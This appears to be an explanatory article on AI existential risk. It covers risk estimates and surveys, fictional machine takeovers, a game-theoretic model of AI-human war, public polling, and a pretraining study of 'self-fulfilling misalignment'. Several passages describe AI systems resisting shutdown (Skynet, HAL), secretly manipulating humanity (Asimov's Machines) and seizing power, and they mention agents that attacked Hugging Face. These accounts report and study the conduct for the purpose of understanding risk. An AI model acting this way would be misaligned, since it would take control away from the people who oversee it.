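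### Who has to prove what?

Carlsmith's method and the survival stories both multiply the probabilities of things that must go wrong, but doubting Carlsmith's premises lowers the estimated risk, while doubting the survival stories raises it. A sceptic who gives a 10 percent chance to any unproved claim would multiply Carlsmith's six premises and get a risk of one in a million. The same sceptic would give each of the four survival stories a 10 percent chance of coming true and get a 66 percent chance of destruction.

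Cappelen and colleagues want people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity survives, instead of only finding fault with stories of its destruction.

Anyone with considered opinions should get about the same answer either way, so the burden of proof shifts only for a reader who fills in the probabilities by default. Carlsmith's table gives a 65 percent chance of no technical plateau and an 80 percent chance of no ban. His third and fourth premises together give a 26 percent chance that alignment fails, and his fifth gives a 40 percent chance that oversight fails. The match is rough, but multiplying the four numbers gives 5.4 percent, his own figure before the value judgement.

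The result also depends on the number of items in the list. Someone who gives every item a 50 percent chance gets 6.25 percent from four items and 1.6 percent from six. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other survival stories, and adding a fifth with a 50 percent chance would halve their figure. Bales imagines people deterring an attack by keeping weapons that would do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth, a scenario that does not fit neatly into any of the four stories.

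It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence that AI systems would permanently defeat all of humanity, because nothing like that has happened, and equally reasonable to ask for strong evidence that a field advancing this fast would reach a technical plateau lasting thousands of years.

### Surveys and forecasts

In the most quoted survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would one day lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question set no date and did not mention takeover, so extinction caused by a plague that terrorists designed with AI would count.

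Estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked an adapted version of the question before the event began, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question.

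Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts that vary with the pace of AI progress. A panel questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026 estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI remains no more than a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5 and 10 percent. Some forecasters expected warning shots, limited incidents that reveal a danger early, to lead to protective rules before so many people died. The measure excludes takeovers in which few people die and includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

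The estimate that drew most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his September response to a colleague's public resignation, in which he wrote that AI could kill all humans and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he called the risk from existing models low, so his estimate is about systems that do not exist yet.

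| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No date | Median 5% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Forecasting Research, slow progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median expert 2% |
| Forecasting Research, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | Median expert 10% |
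| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

Hubinger's figure is among the highest in the table, even though his outcome is the narrowest and his deadline the earliest. He has inside knowledge of the field, but people who expect disaster are also more likely to choose his line of work. Others have also given high estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more than extinction.

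Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and they disagreed far less than the researchers did. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers. These results add almost nothing to the evidence. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, and nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, forecasters or surveys.

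People's probability estimates also show little about what mainly concerns them. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which AI researchers stated their worries in their own words. Across thousands of responses, the worries were mostly social and immediate. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because someone can put 5 percent on extinction and still write about discrimination or surveillance when asked an open question. But the later survey does show that a median estimate of 5 percent does not mean the profession is preoccupied with extinction.

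### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics say that figures like these present guesses as measurements. Carlsmith partly agrees, calling his own numbers "subjective, unstable". Cappelen and colleagues consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each survival story a 5 to 25 percent chance, which puts the risk between about 32 and 81 percent (the paper prints 24 as the lower figure, apparently a slip). Nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past cases, and even a betting market would not help. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", and the winner of such a bet could not collect.

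The usual reply is that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if it were small or impossible to prevent. Calculating in steps also shows where people disagree, because a reader who rejects Carlsmith's total can say which of the six estimates they think is wrong and look for evidence about it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, bears on whether systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, but much less on whether they could ever disempower everyone.

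Both points seem right. The figures cannot justify preferring 5 percent to 15. They are more useful against anyone who puts the risk at practically zero, because that estimate requires great confidence that at least one step in the argument fails, or fair confidence that several do. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a warning of a risk they would never accept in an aeroplane. They have reason to hear it that way, because not knowing whether an aeroplane will crash is also a reason not to fly it.

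### Future people and present ones

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions give great weight to a future that may contain far more people than are alive now. An entry on existential risks in a glossary from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, explains why. If a life in a hundred years matters as much as a life today, and there may be vastly more future lives, then protecting the future is overwhelmingly important even when the risk is small. This reasoning is at the core of longtermism, the view that shaping the long-term future is a key moral priority. The entry also includes the objection that people have special responsibilities to those already alive that they do not have to people who may never be born.

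The dispute over whether to count future people hardly matters if the larger estimates are right. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, even without counting future people. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would be about 800, and only counting future people could make the danger a leading concern for the world. So a longtermist and someone who cares only about the living can agree about what to do if they both accept Hubinger's figure, or even a tenth of it.

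The reply is weaker if nobody dies. If people kept a comfortable life on Earth but lost access to the rest of the galaxy, those alive today might lose very little that they care about. Someone would have to value either the long-term future or self-government for its own sake to call that one of the worst things that could happen.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed its question. It also reports a wider complaint that speculation about the far future distracts society from the harm AI already does through discrimination, invasion of privacy and the erosion of workers' rights.

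The complaint assumes that worry about catastrophe reduces worry about other problems. The RAI UK survey gives some reason to doubt this for AI researchers, who wrote mostly about immediate and social problems when they could name any worry. But the survey cannot show what they would have written if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Even if individuals can worry about both, institutions may have to choose, because legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. An opinion survey cannot show how they would divide that time or money.

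Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of concern. If existential risk can build up from manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, then work on those harms reduces it too. This holds for her accumulative path, but much less for a sudden takeover. Rules against biased hiring software would do little to stop a superintelligent system that had escaped its developers' control. Closer monitoring of AI agents, however, might help against both that system and the smaller break-ins that agents have already committed.

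## How do stories portray a machine takeover?

Most stories about a machine takeover portray it as a war. In the fullest version of this plot, the conflict model, a machine becomes conscious, acts from a human-like motive such as resentment or fear, and attacks people with a visible army. The two sides are close enough in strength to fight for a long time, until people find the machine's weak point and win. Few famous examples include all of these elements.

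| Work | Awakening | Motive | Visible army | Even fight | Weak point | Do people win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Yes | Resentment, wish to rule | Yes | No | Robots cannot make more robots | No |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | It outgrows its design | Its assigned task of preventing war | No, only missiles | No | People look for one and fail | No |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | No | Protecting the mission, perhaps fear | No | One man against one computer | Its memory units | Yes |
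| *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes | Self-protection | Yes | Yes | Its defence network | Yes |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Yes | Need for energy, some disgust | Yes | No, the machines have already won | One man who can bend the simulation | Not yet |

In *R.U.R.*, a scientist at the robot factory secretly alters a few hundred robots to make them more like people, and one of them announces that he wants to be a master. Governments have already armed robots as soldiers, so the robots win easily. They kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But robots cannot reproduce, and the manager's wife has burned the instructions for making them. After their victory, both robots and humans seem certain to die out until two robots fall in love in the last scene.

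*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, is much closer to the technical argument. Its computer needs neither an army nor a motive of revenge to take over, because people have already given it a decisive position and a goal that it takes literally. The American government gives Colossus complete control of its nuclear missiles so that no human error can start a war. Colossus finds its Soviet counterpart and links up with it, and when the two governments cut the line, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. Engineers then secretly try to disarm the warheads, but Colossus has been watching them and detonates two. It offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death.

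HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, takes over only a spaceship. It kills four of the five people aboard after two of them discuss disconnecting it, and the survivor removes its memory units by hand. In *Domination*, Butterick considers HAL the most believable AI in fiction. HAL cannot move about, so it has to act through persuasion and the ship's systems.

In *The Matrix*, the war ended long ago, and the machines now grow people for energy while keeping their minds busy in a simulated world. This wouldn't work as a source of energy, since a human body gives off no more energy than its food supplied, but the plot needs some reason for the machines to keep people alive. Bales's doubt about long-lasting machine rule applies here, because a system strong enough to enslave everyone would probably have no use for slaves.

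### What is left of *The Terminator*?

In *The Terminator*, an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then fights the survivors for decades. When it is about to lose, it sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill the mother of the survivors' leader. Most of the film follows this time-travel plot, but the takeover doesn't depend on it.

The humanoid soldiers are also dispensable. Butterick calls them economically irrational because an AI could find simpler and cheaper ways to fight. He calls the mistake of taking them seriously the "Skynet fallacy", since a fictional AI has to be interesting to watch, which makes it unlikely. This is slightly unfair to the film, in which a soldier from the future explains that the machines gave Terminators human skin so they could get into people's hiding places, and tanks and aircraft do much of the other fighting. But Skynet had won its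 decisive advantage with missiles before any of these machines mattered.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger skluug argues that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, attacks people to protect itself, not out of hatred. The post responds to AI-risk advocates who reject comparisons with *The Terminator* because they think its robots hate humanity. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. The blogger calls this instrumental convergence and suspects that the advocates are thinking of *The Matrix*, where one of the machines' agents gives a speech comparing people to a plague.

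skluug is right about the dialogue, but there is a gap in the argument. Nobody in either film says what Skynet wants to survive *for*. In Bostrom's theory, an agent protects itself because it has something else to achieve, whereas Skynet could simply have the survival instinct that Pinker and LeCun say machines lack. HAL is the better illustration, since it has a mission and believes the crew is endangering it.

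A takeover also doesn't require the machine to become self-aware. Skynet becomes "self-aware" at 2:14 in the morning in *Terminator 2*, but Russell's coffee-fetching agent has the same reason to disable its operator without being aware of anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not become self-aware first either.

According to skluug, the film has a long struggle and a human victory because the plot needs them, since there would be no film if people had no chance. skluug concludes that without them the real danger would be "worse than Terminator", and finds two claims underlying the story: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

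Almost anyone could accept those two claims, which is why they prove less than skluug hopes. Dung and Carlsmith needed several more premises to get from them to disempowerment. The films also contain one of these premises, though skluug's summary omits it. In both films, Skynet has missiles only because people trusted it with their weapons. In the second, people had also removed human decisions from strategic defence altogether.

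### Control without a war

In some older stories, machines take over without any fighting. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", first published in 1909, people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine brings them air, food and conversation. They come to worship it. Kuno, a rebel, complains that people built the Machine to do their will and "we cannot make it do our will now". The Machine has no ambitions of its own. Each technician understands only one part of it, so nobody can repair it when it begins to break down, and its users die when it fails.

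Forster's story is close to gradual disempowerment. The large difference is that his Machine fails, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about an automated society that keeps working perfectly well without needing people.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines that do exactly what their maker asked. The inventor Sledge, whose weapons had destroyed his own world, builds humanoid robots "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They spread from planet to planet, offering free service. Soon they forbid people to drive cars, use sharp tools or take up risky hobbies, and they perform brain surgery on anyone who remains unhappy. The robots have a weak point, a central computer on a distant planet, and Sledge builds a weapon to destroy it. The weapon fails, and the robots operate on Sledge, who wakes up content.

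The robots' directive works like the reward for not seeing unwatered tomatoes. Safety is only one of the things people want, and a machine that pursues it alone will sacrifice the others. Williamson wrote the story before anyone had trained an agent by reinforcement learning.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is harder to judge. Four Machines plan the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, investigates small production errors and suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines allowed for the disobedience and made the errors on purpose, so that their opponents would lose their positions without suffering much harm. Asimov's First Law says a robot may not injure a human being, and the Machines have extended this to humanity as a whole. Their removal would harm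 humanity, so they prevent it, and they keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride.

Byerley finds this horrible, Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov ends the story without settling the disagreement. This is the benevolent ruler again, but the rule is more troubling because people still hold elections and offices, and only Byerley and Calvin know that these no longer decide anything.

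### Why do the machines keep rebelling?

People imagined artificial servants long before they imagined artificial rebels. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with the *Iliad*, in which golden handmaidens help the god Hephaestus in his forge. Medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to own a bronze head that could answer any question, and those stories usually ended with somebody destroying it. Cave and Dihal think stories of revolt recur because people want beings that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". This desire is contradictory because a perfect servant or soldier needs a mind of its own, better than its owner's, and must still obey.

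The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives more practical explanations. Conflict holds an audience's attention, while a perfect world makes a dull story. AI characters in film and television need bodies, and the easiest body to put on screen is an actor's. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that "originality cannot be economically modelled".

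These pressures explain why there is a fight and why the machines look like people, but not what the fight is about. Dihal looks to the history of slavery to explain that. Čapek took "robot" from *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour, and The Conversation describes his robots as consciously styled as slaves against masters. Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* compares the robot uprising with real slave revolts, using *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels. It argues that intelligent machines might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were, and on that reading a human victory is not a happy ending.

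*R.U.R.* supports a reading about class just as well. The robots address a proclamation to all the robots of the world, which would almost certainly have reminded a 1921 audience of the *Communist Manifesto*, and they spare the one man who does manual work. The Royal Society's report suggests colonial history as another source of the fear of machine takeover. European colonizers often justified ruling other peoples by claiming to be more intelligent, so their descendants may have particular reason to fear a more intelligent machine.

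Japanese fiction offers a rough check on where the revolt plot comes from. The report contrasts the Terminator, the usual picture of AI in Britain, with Japan's favourite, a podgy blue robot cat called Doraemon. Japanese studios need conflict, characters with bodies and ticket sales as much as American ones do, so those needs cannot explain the difference. The report also says that Japanese stories present AI less often as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or tool, as one would expect if the revolt plot came from slavery. But this compares only a few famous characters, and Doraemon himself appears in a film, *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, in which a robot rebels and locks up the humans.

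Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, concludes that science fiction is drama for a human audience and should not be mistaken for foresight or an assessment of technology. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further, regarding literal readings of such fiction as damaging and tracing the idea of AI as an existential risk to fictional origins. There is some historical support for her view, since Turing did refer his listeners to the novel *Erewhon*. But an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and the case for instrumental convergence can be stated without drawing on fiction.

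### Good stories and bad evidence

Bostrom's good-story bias is a selection effect. Suppose nine out of ten possible takeovers would be over within a day. Screenwriters would still choose the tenth because it leaves time for a plot, and an audience that had seen fifty such films would have learned nothing about how often takeovers would lead to long wars. If films would show long wars whether or not they were likely, critics also cannot treat the popularity of long wars on screen as evidence that they are unlikely.

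The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to starting a discussion of AI from films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he notes that a novelist can make a character ignorant but cannot write "I don't know" in place of the next event. He parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. A novelist has to choose one weapon and one future, and each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

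He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might start at odds of 1 to 2^100. It would take 98 bits to bring those odds to 1 to 4, and only eight more to reach 64 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility that deserves attention, and somebody who opens the discussion by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

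Yudkowsky complains that people use the films as if they were historical cases from another planet, even though few believe them. He points out that nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He admits to having treated fiction as evidence himself. When somebody cited a character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels as evidence about brain implants, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

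Other critics say the films get the danger itself wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has complained that films like *The Terminator* present a picture "not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built". He is right about the machine's sudden awakening, since developers produce a model through a very large number of small corrections. His criticism applies less to a machine acting on a goal that nobody chose for it, which has happened repeatedly in training.

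Stephen Hawking made the best-known correction to the idea of evil AI. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reports that during a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone told him that people took his views for a belief in "Terminator-style" evil AI. He replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." His example was a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who could flood an anthill without hating ants.

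Hawking's contrast between malice and competence rules out AM as a realistic threat, since the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) keeps five people alive in order to torture them. Skynet is harder to rule out because it has no malice. It attacks because its operators can switch it off, whereas Hawking's dam builder ignores the ants because they can do nothing to stop the dam. An AI system might harm people for either reason, but at different stages. Anything like a war could happen only while people were still dangerous to the system, when self-protection would be a strong reason to harm them. After that, any harm would come from indifference.

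### Thought experiments

The philosopher Huw Price has defended the imagination found in science fiction as "likely to be extremely important" for understanding the range of possible futures. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could agree with much of this, because they object to inferring probabilities from stories, and stories can be useful in other ways.

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" describes a robot that always obeys a rule against harming people and is still not safe. However unlikely the case may be, it is coherent, and that is enough to refute the claim that any robot obeying such a rule would be safe. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* describes Ted Chiang's stories in similar terms, as thought experiments about scientific questions. The Royal Society's report singles out his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, about people's relationships with software creatures that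 usually appear as animals.

The weakness of fiction as a method is that the writer decides what happens. Williamson's robots never consider whether a bored and frightened person has been harmed, though a cleverer machine with the same directive might. A reader absorbed in the story may not notice that the outcome depends on this omission.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more modestly that such stories have public value because they let people debate whether a frightening possibility is plausible and dismiss it if it is not. Stories may also win a hearing for fears that had sounded too far-fetched to discuss. Science fiction covers a wider range of possibilities than the films suggest. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) looked beyond killer robots and searched almost 100 recent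 works for themes relevant to the near future of AI policy.

### Is a long war so unrealistic?

Humans and AI systems could fight for a long time if they were similar in strength, and on some routes to takeover AI systems spend years at roughly human strength. Critics of the conflict model usually assume that a superintelligent machine would win at once, and they are right if it is that strong.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses this case with a standard model of why humans go to war. Two sides are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, side A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of the pot. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. With even chances and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. That leaves 0.2 to share out, so any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for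 both than war. In general, the amount left over is *d*, the share the war would have destroyed, which is why most conflicts end in some kind of deal.

A deal becomes impossible if the sides disagree too much about who would win. Suppose the AI systems put their chances of winning at 70 percent and people put their own at 60 percent. The AI systems will hold out for 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and people for 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than the total of 1 they have to divide. Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of military victory, there has never been such a war to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that software could beat them.

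Shifting strength can also lead to war, even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose people would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 20 percent chance in ten years. A war still destroys a fifth of the resources, and whoever wins today controls the rest in both periods. Fighting now is worth 0.64 to people in each period, or 1.28 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI systems could offer them everything today, worth 1. Ten years later the AI systems could dictate terms, and people would get about what a war would then be worth to them, 0.16. That adds up to 1.16, so people do better by attacking now. A promise of generous terms later would prevent the war if people could rely on it, but nothing in the model makes the stronger side keep its word.

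In *Terminator 2*, people start the war with Skynet because they fear what the machines will become. Goldstein thinks off-switches would be especially hard to bargain over, because agreeing to one weakens the AI in every later negotiation. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that humans cannot. But it is about AI systems dealing with each other, and a promise that another AI can verify may not reassure a frightened government.

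Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities or leave poison gas unused because each has something similar to lose. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Each therefore needs a reason to expect the other to hold back. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to threaten, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

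Goldstein says his model requires rough parity between AI and humanity, so it doesn't apply to a conflict as lopsided as people stepping on an anthill. How long parity lasts depends on how fast AI improves. If the strength of AI systems doubled every year, they would take two years to go from half of humanity's strength to twice it. If it doubled every month, they would take two months, which leaves little time to organize a resistance movement. Even at the slower rate, a war that began evenly would become uneven unless the fighting stopped AI from improving.

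A war of some people and some machines against others seems more likely than the films' war between people and machines. AI systems would have to act together to fight as one side. Goldstein imagines them working up to it through strikes, shared funds and their own police forces, or fighting as guerrillas inside a weak state. The July 2026 agents did cooperate on a large scale, but almost all of them were copies of one model. Governments would also have their own AI systems.

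A long war is conceivable, but it needs a rather narrow set of conditions, and a human victory needs still more. Goldstein's account of the causes is closer to *R.U.R.* than to *The Terminator*. He thinks a civil war would most likely follow the systematic enslavement of AI systems by states, which would give the systems a reason to fight. One of his remedies, which he and Peter Salib develop elsewhere, is to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose valuable trade if they fought. That could help as long as people had something AI systems wanted to buy. It could also speed up a takeover without a war, since legal rights help the robots in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario displace people.

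## Do stories change what people believe and how AI systems behave?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both worry that films mislead people about AI. Researchers could test this by showing a story to some people and not to others, then comparing their beliefs. Few studies have done this with stories about AI. The effect of such stories on language models is easier to study, because developers can train the same model twice on different text.

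### Killer robots in films and surveys

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied public opinion on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. Carpenter and Young write in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several hit films and series they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards.

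Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor reminding people of the films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first. Carpenter and Young call this effect strong but found it only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

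People who already worry about technology may choose to watch more films about it, so the link with heavy viewing does not show that films caused the opposition. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got it, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample and could be due to chance. The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence against the influence of films than it seems, because a question about *The Terminator* is a very mild exposure to the film. If films had made nearly everyone a little more hostile to such weapons years ago, both halves of the sample would already have been more hostile, and the experiment would have missed it.

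The way autonomous weapons are described can change how many people support them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 American survey experiment. Support was 61 percent when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. A weapon's stated purpose therefore seems to matter far more than a frightening name.

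Fiction can also change attitudes in unexpected ways. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, though not on stories about AI in particular. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce trust in politics.

### Polls on the end of humanity

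Within months of ChatGPT's release, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) presented fear of AI as a majority view. It reported a May 2023 poll in which 61 percent of American adults said AI could threaten civilisation. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* adds that 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure.

The figure was 63 percent in a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). It combines 17 percent who thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. The two polls came from different pollsters and asked different questions, so the two-point increase does not show whether fear rose or stayed level.

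The political divide over this fear changed more clearly. In the 2023 poll, about 70 percent of Donald Trump's voters and 60 percent of Joe Biden's thought AI could threaten humanity. In 2026, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between the same two years, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could have seen *The Terminator*, so old films do not easily explain why only one group changed. A likelier reason is that by 2026 Trump was president and was dismissing warnings about extinction.

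The timing also suggests that news matters more than films. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the best-known takeover films were already decades old. In Britain, YouGov (2023) had been asking about threats to human survival for six years when it found a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat. Later events gave people more reasons to worry. In a September 2026 poll of 1,277 adults, described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69 percent said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

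Fiction may still have contributed to the fear. Films, for example, may have given people a picture of machine takeover that later news made seem plausible. The polls measure how common the fear is, but they did not compare people who had seen such films with otherwise similar people who had not, so its cause remains unknown.

How common the fear of AI is depends on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival. In a different poll of 3,008 registered voters in the early summer of 2026, only 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The figures are compatible, because someone can be concerned about a very unlikely disaster. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the same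 voters listed AI among their two top issues. The Quinnipiac respondents also worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself, whereas a public brought up on the conflict model would be expected to fear AI itself more.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The text used to pretrain a language model contains a lot of science fiction, along with news about misbehaving chatbots and essays on why AI systems might seize power. As the model learns to predict this text, it learns what a character described as an AI is likely to do next. Developers later train the model to act as an assistant and tell it that it is an AI. If the AIs in its training text mostly lie and resist shutdown, the model may do the same.

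In that case, predicting that AI will misbehave would help make it misbehave. Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems with colleagues, called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training several versions of a model and varying what each one learned about AI. The model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For one version, the researchers filtered out documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. These made up about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced them with other text.

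For other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries, and showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. About a third of the questions had no matching training documents, so the researchers could check whether a version had learned anything beyond the situations in those documents. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer. The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after post-training, when the researchers told the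 model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in about the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

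Text about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, cutting misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Answers also improved on the questions without matching documents.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Adding them throughout training raised the rate of misbehavior only from 45 to 51 percent, and made no difference on the questions without matching documents. A model choosing between the two answers at random would score 50 percent, so neither figure shows much inclination to misbehave. Adding the bad examples late in training produced a rate of 67 percent, which is stronger evidence of harm.

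Post-training then reversed part of the result. The version trained throughout on text depicting misaligned AI chose the misaligned answer 21 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The benefit disappeared when the bad examples came late, so their timing seems to matter as well as their number. These results do not fit the simple hypothesis that stories about bad AI make models behave badly.

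The experiment has other limits. Training each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. The models also only had to choose between two written answers. That is much easier than carrying out a long plan, which these models could not have done.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed technical papers and news about AI along with the stories. Essays warning about takeover could be as harmful as *The Terminator*, and the experiment wouldn't show the difference. Tice and colleagues did test fiction by itself, using old novels with an admirable AI written in, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers point out that most of the text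 in a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot.

The results give little support to the view that writers should stop imagining dangerous AI. Adding examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned answers much more than removing text about AI did. Many of those examples even described an AI that considered doing harm and decided against it.

### "The beginning of a dramatic story"

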